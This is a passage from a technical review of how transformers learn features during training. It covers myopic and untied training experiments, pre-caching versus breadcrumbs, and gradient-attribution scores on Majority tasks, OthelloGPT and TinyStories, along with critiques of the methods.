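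In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction*, Huang, Liang and Yang (2024) trained both layers, one after the other, and proved how fast each approaches its largest-margin direction. They allowed only one correct continuation per sequence. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), they trained the two layers together on yes-or-no questions about strings of a's and b's.

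One task was to decide whether the pairs "ab" and "ba" occur an even number of times in total in a string, which is true exactly when its first and last letters match. In the first phase of training, attention changed quickly until its outputs for the two answers were separable. In the second, attention stayed almost constant while the output layer grew slowly towards the largest-margin direction.

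The other question, whether the number of b's is even, is too hard for this model to answer in a single pass, but the model can answer it by writing out intermediate results. Each intermediate result is then a next token, so the model can learn it through the direct part of the gradient.

Shi and Cao (2025), in *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks*, studied a walker on a circle of $K$ points that moves clockwise with probability $p$ and counter-clockwise otherwise. Unlike in the five-cell world, the tokens are the walker's positions, so the last token contains all the information in the sequence that helps predict the next one. They proved that, for $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 and long enough sequences, gradient descent trains the network to attend almost entirely to the last token. The value matrix, which turns the attention output into a prediction, converges to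 the true table of step probabilities.

The proof fails when the walk is deterministic ($p = 0$ or 1), although prediction should then be easiest. Suppose the input covers a whole number of laps. Starting from zero weights, attention averages over all positions, and because every point appears equally often, the average is the same for every input. The gradient then contains no information about which position matters, and accuracy stays at $1/K$, the level of guessing. Random starting weights help, although training can still take longer. So a feature can fully determine the next token and still receive no training signal, because the signal also depends on what the rest of the network already computes.

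### The first steps on natural text

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed attention-only transformers with several layers, trained on ordinary text from small random weights. They gave up on the end of training and calculated its beginning. The largest terms of the gradient are simple statistics of the text. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix is approximately $s\eta \bar{B}$, where $\bar{B}$ records which token directly follows which. The value matrices are approximately

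$$\frac{s(s-1)}{2}\, \eta^2\, \bar{\Phi}^\top \bar{B}^\top$$

where $\bar{\Phi}$ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the context. The weights that decide where attention goes start with terms in $\eta^4$.

The layers therefore learn at very different speeds. At $s\eta = 0.02$, the factors multiplying these statistics are about $2 \times 10^{-2}$ for the output matrix, $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for the value matrices and $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for the attention weights. The model first learns which token tends to follow which, then what the wider context adds, and only later which earlier tokens to attend to.

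The leading terms are the same in every layer. At this stage, each layer contributes to the prediction at its own position, and no layer yet computes information for another to use. Pre-caching requires a later layer to use an earlier layer's output, and that path includes an extra factor of the value weights, which are still tiny. So in this model, almost all of the earliest learning is for the immediate prediction.

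The guarantee covers only a short period, ending at about $s\eta = 0.02$ for four layers and contexts of 256 tokens. Im and colleagues report from experiments that the learned weights stay close to the formulas for longer, but the theorem does not explain how the layers later come to differ.

### Why the proofs say little about middle layers

In the collapse theorem, each context has its own free vector. That vector affects only the loss for its own context, and no shared weights produce it, so the gradient it receives is entirely direct. The theorem therefore shows that direct learning on its own brings together the vectors of contexts that need the same predictions. It does not show whether this still happens when later losses and shared weights favour keeping them apart.

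The proofs for one-layer models include attention but cannot cover the two-step circuits that need pre-caching. Muşat and colleagues proved a result about induction heads, which are one such circuit, but only in a model with three trainable parameters.

The closest evidence for middle layers comes from measurements in *Structure Before Collapse*. The grouping by next token was generally strongest in the later layers. In the colour-and-shape language, earlier and middle layers could still show the shared attributes while the final layer was losing them. In the other two languages, the upper layers often showed both patterns at once.

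These networks made only one prediction per example, so pre-caching for later predictions cannot explain why the attributes were preserved. A middle layer can therefore keep information that the final layer merges simply because more layers of computation follow it.

The proofs give a reason to expect useful features to dominate near the output, and perhaps for the gap between them and other features to widen with depth. For example, two Othello boards with the same legal moves should have similar vectors in OthelloGPT's last layer, but no theorem limits how much their vectors can differ in the fourth layer.

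## Retraining with one route blocked

Our knowledge of the middle layers of deep transformers comes from experiments. In one kind, researchers block a route by which the gradient can produce a feature, train a network with that route blocked, and check what the network has lost. They have done this for pre-caching and circuit sharing, but they can't block direct learning without removing the prediction itself. These experiments therefore test where useless features come from, and provide less evidence about how strongly training favours useful ones.

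### Myopic and untied training

Attention carries information between positions as keys and values. For each position $j$, a head multiplies the residual stream $h_j$ by two weight matrices to get a key, $W_K h_j$, and a value, $W_V h_j$. At position $i$, the head compares the keys with a query computed from $h_i$ to set its attention weights, then takes the weighted sum of the values.

Myopic training leaves this computation unchanged but puts a stop-gradient on the keys and values from other positions. The loss at position $i$ then trains only what the network computes at that position, not what it computes at earlier ones. This removes pre-caching at every position but leaves circuit sharing in place.

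Rofin and colleagues introduced untied training, in which the model switches to a second set of weights at a chosen position. This blocks circuit sharing across that position but not pre-caching. If training is both myopic and untied, nothing after the split affects the weights used before it. Rofin and colleagues compare the resulting network to a patient whose brain hemispheres cannot communicate.

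### What a network loses without pre-caching

Wu and colleagues devised myopic training to test whether pre-caching or the breadcrumbs hypothesis explains why earlier positions contain information that is useful at later ones. A myopic network can only learn breadcrumbs, which are features that already help the current prediction. The *myopia gap*, the difference between its loss and that of an ordinary network, therefore measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss.

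They also define a *local myopia bonus*. To measure it, they keep everything an ordinary network has computed at earlier positions, but retrain the computation at the current position purely for the current prediction. The bonus is the resulting drop in loss, which shows how much worse the ordinary network's current prediction is because the computation at each position also prepares for later ones.

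The one-weight network from the section on the three routes has both a myopia gap and a bonus. Ordinary training ends at $w = 1.4$ with a total loss of 0.100. Myopic training ignores the effect of $r_1$ on $L_2$ and ends at $w = 1.33$ with a loss of 0.111, so the myopia gap is 0.011. To compute the bonus, we keep the old $r_1 = 1.4$ as the input to position 2 and use a new weight to produce the number that each position uses for its own prediction. The best new weight is 1.3, which lowers the loss to 0.090, so the bonus is 0.010.

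Wu and colleagues first tested a task that needs pre-caching. The inputs at position $n$ are a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The network has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The sine of the current input never appears in the current target, but it may appear in the next ten targets. A two-layer network can compute each sine in its first layer, at the position where the input arrives, and add up ten of them in its second. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines in advance, the second layer has to compute all ten from the raw inputs. The table gives the loss divided by $p$. A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

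| $p$ | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |

Linear probes found the sine of the current input in the ordinary network's first layer. Pre-caching occurred even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of the sines never affect any later target. Circuit sharing could not help the myopic network, because the sine of the current input does not help predict the immediate target at any position.

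A multiplication experiment gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, either to five places or to ten. The padding is trivial to predict, so a network can use those positions for other computation. The ordinary network did better with the longer padding, getting 99% of its five-digit by five-digit products right. The myopic network's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that it did not learn to use the extra positions and that the longer input also made the relevant digits harder to locate through attention.

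On ordinary text the gap was much smaller. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a dataset built from web searches:

| Network | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Retrained for the current prediction, with the ordinary network's past | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

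The myopia gap is 0.12 nats and the local bonus is 0.02. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary network's loss by 2.05 nats and the myopic network's by 1.93, or 94% as much. Most of what later positions use must therefore have been computed to help earlier predictions, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts. The myopic network did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where it can use all its computation to predict the next token, but fell behind as the earlier text grew longer.

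Wu and colleagues also trained Pythia language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size. Their dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training. These networks may have kept some of their pre-cached features through myopic training, so the measured gaps probably understate the gap for a network trained myopically from the start. Even so, in ordinary training of the 410-million-parameter model, the gradient from the immediate loss was larger than the gradient from later losses throughout.

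Newer evidence suggests that larger models prepare more for later words, though it concerns a different kind of preparation. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice of "a" or "an" depends on the noun that follows. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when that was correct, while models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer always chose "a". Features for the planned noun were active before the article, and removing them made the correct "an" less likely. But these features help predict the next token, so direct learning could have produced them. In rhyming couplets, where the planned word comes at the end of a line, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

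The local bonus of 0.02 suggests that preparing for later tokens only slightly worsens the current prediction. Monea and colleagues tested a network with separate slots for storage and prediction. It beat a network that had the same extra computation but used one slot for both jobs by only about 0.02 nats, and the advantage did not grow with size. Its advantage over a standard transformer was larger, at 0.042 nats with 53 million parameters and 0.068 with 1.7 billion, but the second slot also adds computation. The two figures of 0.02 measure different things, but both suggest that the conflict between storage and prediction is small.

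### Majority and Conditioned Majority

Wu and colleagues left circuit sharing in place in their experiments and mostly measured loss. Rofin and colleagues blocked each route separately, then both together, on two tasks where they knew which features a solution needs.

The first is Majority, where the ten outputs repeat the most frequent of the ten random inputs. Conditioned Majority has the same format and three-token vocabulary, but its outputs are the token that most often directly follows an "A" in the input. If several tokens tie, each output is a random choice among them.

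The expected solution to Conditioned Majority has two attention steps, like an induction head. In the first layer, each position records whether the preceding token was A. In the second, a head attends to the positions that follow an A and counts the tokens there. For example, in the input B A C A C B A B C B, the tokens that follow an A are C, C and B, so the output is C.

The experiment tests the features "most frequent token so far" for Majority and "the preceding token is A" for Conditioned Majority. Neither helps predict the next token in the input phase, because that token is random. Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer networks with ten seeds for each variant, and the untied variants switched weights at the tenth token. The table gives the accuracy on the first output token, which is the hardest to predict because a network can predict later outputs by copying earlier ones.

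| Training | Pre-caching | Sharing between phases | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | yes | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Untied | yes | no | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Myopic | no | yes | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ± 0.01 |
| Myopic and untied | no | no | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.09 |

Majority does not need pre-caching, because one head can count the input tokens directly. Even with both routes blocked, the late weights could usually recover the answer, presumably because each early vector still encodes its own token.

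Both myopic variants failed to learn Conditioned Majority, as the argument about circuits with two attention steps predicts. Their accuracy was 0.76, but random guessing would succeed roughly half the time. This is because ties are common in such short sequences, and any of the tied tokens must count as correct, since the other networks could not otherwise have reached 1.00. A network can improve on guessing without the two-step circuit, for example by choosing the most common token overall, which is also more likely to be the most common one after "A".

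Rofin and colleagues then trained probes on the residual stream after the first layer. In both tasks, the networks with both routes blocked had the most fragile representation of the feature in the input phase. Restoring either route made the probes more accurate.

For Majority, both improvements make sense. Circuit sharing can spread the feature back from the output phase, and later positions can also use a running count if pre-caching has taught the model to compute one. It is less clear why circuit sharing alone should help in Conditioned Majority, where "the preceding token is A" does not help the immediate prediction in either phase. One possible reason is that copying earlier outputs rewards attention to recent tokens. Because the weights are shared, the model might then attend to recent tokens in the input phase too, and pick up the preceding token by accident.

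Oddly, the untied network represented "the preceding token is A" better than the ordinary network did, although it had one route fewer. From the influence scores, Rofin and colleagues concluded that the untied network learned the feature through pre-caching, but the scores for the ordinary network showed no clear pattern. They suspect that gradient from the output phase pushed the ordinary network towards a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut. Capacity may also explain part of the difference, because the untied network has twice as many weights and its early set only has to handle the input phase.

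In either case, sharing weights can interfere with a feature as well as spread it. Kim found something similar in language models without blocking any gradients. In a 12-layer transformer, a probe could read the previous token well up to layer 10, but the probe's loss rose from 2.16 to 3.98 nats by the last layer, as the network's computation shifted towards predicting the next token. In a model with separate weights for storage and prediction, the probe's loss was only 2.03 nats at the top of the 12-layer storage tower. Information about the previous token gradually faded over the later layers of the prediction tower.

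### Othello and children's stories

Rofin and colleagues also trained a myopic OthelloGPT. Their version is smaller than the original, with six layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and they trained it for 5,000 steps on about five million random games. The myopic network was much less stable during training and never predicted moves as well as the ordinary network. Probes also recovered the board from it much less accurately.

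This loss is larger than we would expect from a simple account of circuit sharing. Nearly every square matters for the next move at some point in some game, so the shared weights should learn to represent it even without pre-caching. But working out the board takes several steps, and the network may need earlier positions to hold partial results, such as which discs a past move turned over. Some of those results may not help the predictions made at those positions. If so, myopic training would weaken the representation of useful squares as well as useless ones.

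For natural language, Rofin and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The networks had four layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. They were trained on sequences of 64 tokens for 1,000 steps, with ten seeds for each kind of training. The ordinary networks reached a loss of 2.53 ± 0.10 and the myopic ones 3.29 ± 0.02. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 13 and 27, where a perplexity of 13 means the same uncertainty as choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

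Rofin and colleagues trained probes for the ten most common parts of speech, the ten most common grammatical relations between words, and the position of a token in the full story. They found little difference between the two kinds of network and concluded that a network can learn simple syntax without pre-caching. The influence scores are consistent with this conclusion for syntax, but they suggest that pre-caching plays a role for the story position.

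### Weaker probes or weaker networks?

Myopic networks are worse at their task, and a network that has learned less may represent every feature less well. So if a probe for a particular feature works less well on a myopic network, that does not show that ordinary networks learn the feature through pre-caching.

Majority avoids this problem best, because all four variants got at least 96% of the first outputs right. They still differed in how well they represented the feature in the input phase, and poor performance cannot explain much of that difference. This is good evidence that pre-caching and circuit sharing produce useless features, at least in a two-layer network with a vocabulary of three.

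In Conditioned Majority, it is harder to tell whether the weak feature caused the poor accuracy. According to the theory, the myopic network fails because it never learns to record the preceding token. But a network that failed for some other reason would probably lack the record too, because nothing in its second layer would use it. The sine task has the same weakness, although the theory makes a more specific prediction there, and the myopic network's loss at $p = 1$ was no better than that of always answering zero.

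The Othello result is the weakest of the set. It rests on one seed, and when training is unstable, a single run may be unrepresentative. It also covers the board as a whole, without separating useful squares from useless ones. If the lack of pre-caching explains the result, the myopic network should lose more accuracy on useless squares, since it can still learn useful ones directly. Undertraining alone would give no particular reason to expect that pattern.

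TinyStories provides some evidence against the undertraining explanation, because the syntax probes performed almost the same despite a much higher loss. But syntax may be too easy a test. Many words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can often identify it from the encoding of the current token, which even a poor network retains.

A better comparison would match the networks by loss. An ordinary TinyStories network must pass through a loss of 3.29 on its way to 2.53, and researchers could probe it at that point. If it already represents a feature better than the finished myopic network does, poor prediction alone can't explain the myopic network's weaker representation.

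### Why the loss gap is so much larger on TinyStories

The myopia gap is 0.76 nats on TinyStories, more than six times the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues measured with GPT-2. Both experiments used sequences of 64 tokens, so the amount of context does not explain the difference. In the Pythia models, the gap grew with model size. If that trend extends to smaller networks, the tiny network trained on TinyStories should have a smaller gap than GPT-2, so size does not explain the difference either.

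The training data may matter. Stories repeat names and objects, and a network can predict a repetition with an induction head, which needs pre-caching. But a measurement by Kim suggests that losing this kind of circuit is not enough to explain a gap of 0.76. Disabling the three strongest previous-token heads in an ordinary 92-million-parameter transformer raised its average loss on web text by only 0.096 nats. That is close to the GPT-2 gap and far below the TinyStories one. (The comparison is rough, since disabling heads in a finished network differs from never learning them, and stories may depend on repetition more than web text does.)

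Another possible explanation is the length of training. The TinyStories networks saw about a million sequences, counting repeats, compared with 4.6 million for GPT-2. If myopic training is mainly slower, the gap might shrink with more training. Rofin and colleagues found that the myopic loss was much higher from very early in training, which could mean either that the network learns more slowly or that it is permanently limited.

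The most interesting possibility is that the two groups blocked slightly different gradients. Wu and colleagues put the stop-gradient on the residual stream *before* multiplying it by the key and value weights. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient *after* computing the keys and values. In symbols, with sg for stop-gradient, the value from another position $j$ is

$$W_V\,\text{sg}(h_j) \quad \text{for Wu and colleagues,} \qquad \text{sg}(W_V h_j) \quad \text{for Rofin and colleagues}$$

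Neither version lets a later loss change $h_j$. However, in the first version the loss can still train $W_V$ to extract useful information from other positions, and in the second it cannot. Let $a_{ij}$ be the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $g_i$ the slope of the loss at $i$ with respect to the head's output there. The gradients for $W_V$ are then

$$g_i \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} h_j\Big)^{\!\top} \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_i\,(a_{ii} h_i)^\top$$

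The second version keeps only the part that comes from a position attending to itself. If a head at position 50 spreads its attention evenly, that part has a weight of one fiftieth. If a head attends only to the preceding token, the weight is zero. The same applies to $W_K$, so the second version makes it impossible to train what other positions compute and also makes it harder to learn how to read them.

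This would not stop a network from learning Majority, where uniform attention is enough and the value weights can learn from each position's attention to itself. It could do much more damage in language and Othello, where heads have to find particular earlier tokens. If Rofin and colleagues' code matches their description, part of the 0.76 therefore comes from undertrained key and value weights, and the same problem may have contributed to the unstable Othello run. Training the TinyStories network once with the stop-gradient in each of the two places would show how much of the 0.76 this explains.

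## Tracing a feature's origin through a training run

Blocking a route shows whether a network can learn a feature without it, but not which route produced the feature in an ordinary network, where all three are open. Researchers also cannot use blocking on direct learning. Rofin and colleagues therefore also developed an attribution method that leaves training unchanged and measures, at every step, how far each part of the gradient moves a feature towards its value in the finished network.

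### Two identical training runs

The scores depend on the finished network, so Rofin and colleagues train the same network twice:

1. They train it normally and freeze the final weights, $\theta^*$.
2. They fit linear probes to the frozen network's residual stream on validation data, one for each feature, layer and position. Each probe supplies a direction $w$.
3. They retrain from scratch with the same starting weights, data order and random seed, so that the second run repeats the first and ends at $\theta^*$.
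4. At each batch of the second run, they split the gradient into its direct, pre-cached and shared parts for each chosen layer and position, and score each part against each feature.
5. They add up the scores over all batches.

Saving every gradient part during the first run would make the second run unnecessary but take up far too much disk space. The second run is much slower than the first because it computes gradients with and without the stop-gradient for each chosen layer and position, and does a further backward pass for each probe. This extra computation limits the method to small networks.

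### Feature mismatch and influence

For a given input, let $f_t = \langle w, r_t \rangle$ be the feature's value at training step $t$, and $f^*$ its value in the finished network. The *feature mismatch* is half the squared difference:

$$R_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_t - f^*)^2$$

The target is the finished network's reading, even when that reading is wrong. If a disc's true label is 1 but the finished network's reading is 0.6, a reading of 0.6 has zero mismatch.

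The *influence* of a gradient part $G$ is the slope of the mismatch as the weights move along $G$. By the chain rule,

$$I(G) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} R(\theta_t + \varepsilon G)\Big|_{\varepsilon = 0} = \langle \nabla_\theta R_t, G \rangle = (f_t - f^*)\,\langle \nabla_\theta f_t, G \rangle$$

Gradient descent moves the weights along $-G$, so the step brings the feature closer to its final value when the influence is positive and takes it further away when the influence is negative. For example, if $f_t = 0.2$, $f^* = 0.9$ and $\langle \nabla_\theta f_t, G \rangle = -2$, the step raises $f$, and the influence is $(-0.7) \times (-2) = 1.4$.

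Because the formula is linear in $G$, the influences of the three parts add up to the influence of the full gradient. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the mismatch by approximately

$$R_{t+1} - R_t \approx -\eta\,\big(I_{\text{direct}} + I_{\text{pre-cached}} + I_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

If we add this up over all steps, the left side reduces to the last mismatch minus the first. The last is zero, since the second run ends at $\theta^*$, so

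$$R_0 \approx \eta \sum_t \big(I_{\text{direct}} + I_{\text{pre-cached}} + I_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

The three parts therefore sum to the initial mismatch. The factor $(f_t - f^*)$ gives more weight to a part that acts early, when the feature is still far from its final value.

### How accurate the first-order sum is

The one-weight network from the section on the three routes shows both the method and its error. The feature is $r_1$, which starts at 0 and ends at 1.4, so the initial mismatch is 0.98. Following gradient descent to the end gives these sums, already multiplied by the learning rate:

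| Learning rate | Direct | Pre-cached | Shared | Sum | Initial mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.149 | 0.579 | 0.579 | 1.307 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.089 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 1.005 | 0.98 |

The direct part contributes one seventh of the first step but only about 9% of the total at the lower rate, because it opposes the feature's growth once $r_1$ exceeds 1.

At the higher rate, the sum is a third too large. If a step changes the feature by $\delta$, the mismatch falls by $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ less than the first-order estimate, at least when the feature responds linearly to the weights. The estimate is therefore too high for any step that moves the feature, and the total excess grows if the feature keeps fluctuating around its final value.

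*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses a similar sum to trace how one training example affected the loss on a test example. It drops terms of order $\eta^2$ and suggests checking each step's estimate against the actual change. Rofin and colleagues do not report such a check or a comparison of the total with the initial mismatch.

The error can be large in real networks. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) used first-order sums to divide the fall in training loss among the weights of small image classifiers. When they trained with Adam, the optimiser that Rofin and colleagues use, the sums overestimated the total fall by 75% to 973%. Lan, Liu and colleagues reduced the error to below 0.1% by also computing gradients partway through each step and at its end.

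Errors can even reverse the sign of a sum of first-order terms. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained language models on a second task and tracked the loss on the first. One part of that loss, which they call leakage, rises when the model gives less total probability to the first task's possible answers. In one run, the first-order terms over 128 updates added up to a fall in leakage of 0.464 nats, but leakage rose by 0.136 nats. However, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found little difference in practice between first-order and second-order values, though it warns that first-order terms alone give poor guarantees.

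All these measurements are of losses, so we can't use them to determine how large the error is for a feature in OthelloGPT. We also have no particular reason to expect the first-order error to inflate all three parts by the same factor, which would keep their proportions right, because the error depends on how the parts combine within each step.

The choice of inputs may add a further error. The derivation above follows one input through training, but Rofin and colleagues measure the mismatch on each training batch, using the same batch that produces the newest gradient. Lan and colleagues point out that measuring a step's benefit on the mini-batch used to compute it overestimates the benefit for the data as a whole. Measuring the mismatch on separate inputs would avoid this.

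### Splitting Adam's step

Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and steps along $m$ divided by the square root of $v$ rather than along the current gradient. This division makes the step nonlinear, so applying Adam separately to each of the three parts of the gradient would give steps that do not add up to the real one.

Rofin and colleagues solve this by keeping a separate running average for each part, where $s$ stands for direct, pre-cached or shared:

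$$m_t^{(s)} = \beta_1 m_{t-1}^{(s)} + (1 - \beta_1)\, G_t^{(s)}$$

They compute $v$ from the full gradient as usual and use the same scaling for all three parts:

$$\text{step}^{(s)} = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} \cdot \frac{m_t^{(s)}}{1 - \beta_1^t}$$

Here $\hat v_t$ is $v$ with Adam's correction for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The three steps sum exactly to Adam's step, and each replaces $G$ in the influence formula.

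This substitution reverses the sign. The gradient points uphill and the step already includes a minus sign, so the formula gives a *negative* influence to a step that reduces the mismatch. The published scores must use the opposite sign, because their totals are positive even though training has to bring the mismatch down to zero. In the results below, a positive score means movement towards the final value.

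The split is exact, but it does not show what would happen without one of the parts. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of that weight's gradient. In the one-weight network, the parts are −1, −3 and −3, so the direct part gets credit for one seventh of the step. If we delete that part, the gradient changes from −7 to −6 and the step stays the same. A part can therefore have a positive influence even if removing it would not change that step.

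The running averages also mix gradients from different steps. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a common setting, Lan and colleagues put the average delay at nine steps. This delay can matter because Ruscio and colleagues found that, over a whole run, older gradients pushed leakage up while the newest ones pushed it down. So a negative influence may come from a gradient that would have helped at the step when the network computed it.

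Scoring raw gradients would avoid the problem. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) recommends this because, in its experiments on modular arithmetic, raw gradients were much more closely connected to the features than the optimiser's updates were. But a raw gradient only shows which small change to the weights would have reduced the loss fastest at that moment, and the weights may have moved differently. Adam's actual steps are therefore better for tracing what built a feature, although it would be useful to know whether the two scores give the same ranking.

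### Which part of the gradient favours useful squares

We can test the method on Majority because we know where its feature should come from. Rofin and colleagues found that the influence on "most frequent token so far" was mostly shared in the input phase and became mostly direct at position 10, the first position where the prediction depends on it.

For Othello, they traced their smaller, six-layer version of OthelloGPT, again with a single seed. It has about 4.7 million parameters, while the standard model has 25.3 million, according to Cao and colleagues. To save computation, they scored only the 16 central squares at every fourth move from the 4th to the 56th, which still makes 224 probes per layer.

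The probes predict 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move, −1 for an opponent's disc and 0 for an empty square. At each step, Rofin and colleagues used the flipping test to split the batch into boards where the square was useful and boards where it was useless, then computed a mismatch for each group. They used the same probe and the same gradient parts for both groups.

The table gives their 95% intervals and adds the midpoints and differences. The midpoints of the three parts add up to the midpoint of the combined score, so they are probably close to the averages.

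| Part | Useful squares | Useless squares | Midpoints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 | 7.6 and −1.0 | +8.6 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 | −0.7 and 1.8 | −2.5 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 | 8.6 and 6.4 | +2.2 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 | 15.6 and 7.2 | +8.35 |

The direct part accounts for the whole gap between useful and useless squares, since the differences in the other two nearly cancel. This agrees with the prediction that useless features lack the direct part. It also answers an earlier worry, that discs which matter now may be more likely to matter for the next few moves and so receive more pre-caching as well. In this run they received less. (The intervals describe variation within one training run, so another seed could give a different breakdown.)

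For useless squares, circuit sharing accounts for 6.4 of the total influence of 7.2. Pre-caching adds 1.8, and the direct part subtracts about 1.0, although its interval includes zero. Much of the shared influence is probably direct learning at other moves, where the same square is useful.

The near-zero direct influence on useless squares is surprising because the direct gradient at move 20 comes from all the games in the batch, including those in which the same square is useful. Since the network uses the same weights for every game, training on those games could have improved its representation of the square in the others too. On average it apparently did not, so the direct gradient seems to train the network to represent a square on some boards but not others. This would make sense if the network learns partly separate circuits for particular legal moves.

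The direct part's influence on useful squares is almost as large as the shared part's, 7.6 against 8.6, even though it comes from only one of about sixty losses. Perhaps what the network learns at other moves transfers poorly. The direct part's figure may also be too high, because Rofin and colleagues measure the mismatch on the training batch, where the direct gradient comes from the same boards whose readings they score.

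### What the Othello scores leave open

The combined scores add little to what the probes already show. To first order, a combined score equals the initial mismatch, which is larger if the feature ends up further from its starting value. For example, suppose the feature's value is 0 for every disc in the untrained network, and 0.9 for useful discs and 0.6 for useless ones in the finished network. The initial mismatches are then 0.405 and 0.18, and their ratio of 2.25 is close to the ratio of 15.6 to 7.2. A lower combined score for useless squares may therefore only reflect that the finished network represents them more weakly. The new information is in how the total divides into parts.

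The size of the scores is also hard to interpret. Two readings between −1 and 1 have a mismatch of at most 2, so a combined score of 15.6 is too large to be the average initial mismatch for one square, unless the untrained network's readings were far outside that range. The scores may be totals over many boards or positions, or the first-order sum may be much too high. If the scores are totals over boards, the more common kind of board will also tend to score higher.

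Results for single squares and moves are noisier than the averages. Rofin and colleagues call them "quite noisy" and found that they change over the course of a game. Later in the game, the direct part generally seemed to matter less relative to the pre-cached part, though they want more experiments before drawing a conclusion. We might expect the opposite, since fewer moves remain to prepare for. One possible reason is that OthelloGPT often predicts late moves before it has computed the whole board, as Nanda and colleagues found. If predicting the next move requires less of the board at that stage, the direct part would contribute less to learning the board.

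Useful and useless squares may also differ in ways unrelated to the next token. The comparison partly controls for location and move number, because the same probe scores the same square at the same move in both groups. But the games differ, including in how often the disc on that square has changed colour. The network can easily recover the colour of a disc that has never flipped from the turn on which it was placed, but it has to work out each flip for a disc that has changed colour several times.

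The choice of labels affects what a probe measures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes on OthelloGPT with a linear model that used only where each move had placed a disc and ignored flips. With the labels black, white and empty, adding the residual stream did not improve the linear model's accuracy. With the labels mine, theirs and empty, it raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. Rofin and colleagues use the second kind of label, so their probes measure a board that takes flips into account. However, if useless discs have flipped more often than useful ones, the useless discs would be harder to represent even if training had no preference for useful features.

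Researchers could test this by comparing pairs of boards on which a disc has flipped equally often and equally recently, but is useful on only one of the two. If the direct part still accounted for the gap, flips would not explain it.

### Syntax and story position in TinyStories

In the language experiment, Rofin and colleagues repeated the attribution with ten seeds. At each position from 30 to 39, they scored the same features they had probed.

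For parts of speech and grammatical relations, the direct influence was larger than the pre-cached influence in all four layers. This fits the small difference between the probes on ordinary and myopic networks. It also makes sense because these features are immediately useful. For example, knowing that a word is an adjective helps to predict the noun after it.

The pattern was different for position in the story, which runs from 0 at the first token of the full story to 1 at the last. The network receives only an extract with a random starting point, so it has to infer the position from the content. The direct influence was larger in layer 1, but the pre-cached influence was larger in layers 2 and 3. Information about how far a story has progressed could help predict many later words, which may be why the losses on those words helped the network learn the feature.

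In layer 4 the direct influence was again slightly larger. If the layer-4 vector is the one after the last block, as in the definitions, its pre-cached influence is always zero. The comparison then only tests whether the direct influence is positive, which provides little evidence about pre-caching.

Pre-caching began to affect the story position only partway through training, which Rofin and colleagues take as a hint that a circuit using the feature had formed. The theory of induction heads predicts a similar delay, because the gradient from later losses stays weak until higher layers use what they read.

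These results compare only the direct and pre-cached parts. In Othello, the shared part was the largest for both kinds of square, and it could be large in language too. A noun at position 35 needs much the same processing as a noun at position 12, so the network may learn most of the syntax it uses at one position from training on others. "Mostly direct" therefore means more direct than pre-cached, and the direct part may still be a small share of the total.

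### Features that change direction during training

The method tracks one fixed direction for each feature, taken from the finished network. This suits the board state in OthelloGPT, which linear probes can read well, but it misses anything the network stores non-linearly. It also assumes that the final direction was the relevant one throughout training.

Suppose pre-caching teaches the network to store a disc's colour along direction $u$ during the first 1,000 steps, and the direct part then moves it to direction $w$. If $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular, the projection onto $w$ stays near zero while the network learns the colour and changes only when the colour moves. Tracing the feature by this projection would therefore attribute it to the direct part, even though pre-caching built it.

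Two studies of language models track features without fixing their directions in advance. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) learns a single set of features for several checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) and measures how strongly each feature is present in each one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a related method to the output matrix and gives each feature a separate direction at every checkpoint. Neither splits the gradient by route, but researchers could combine such a split with these methods.

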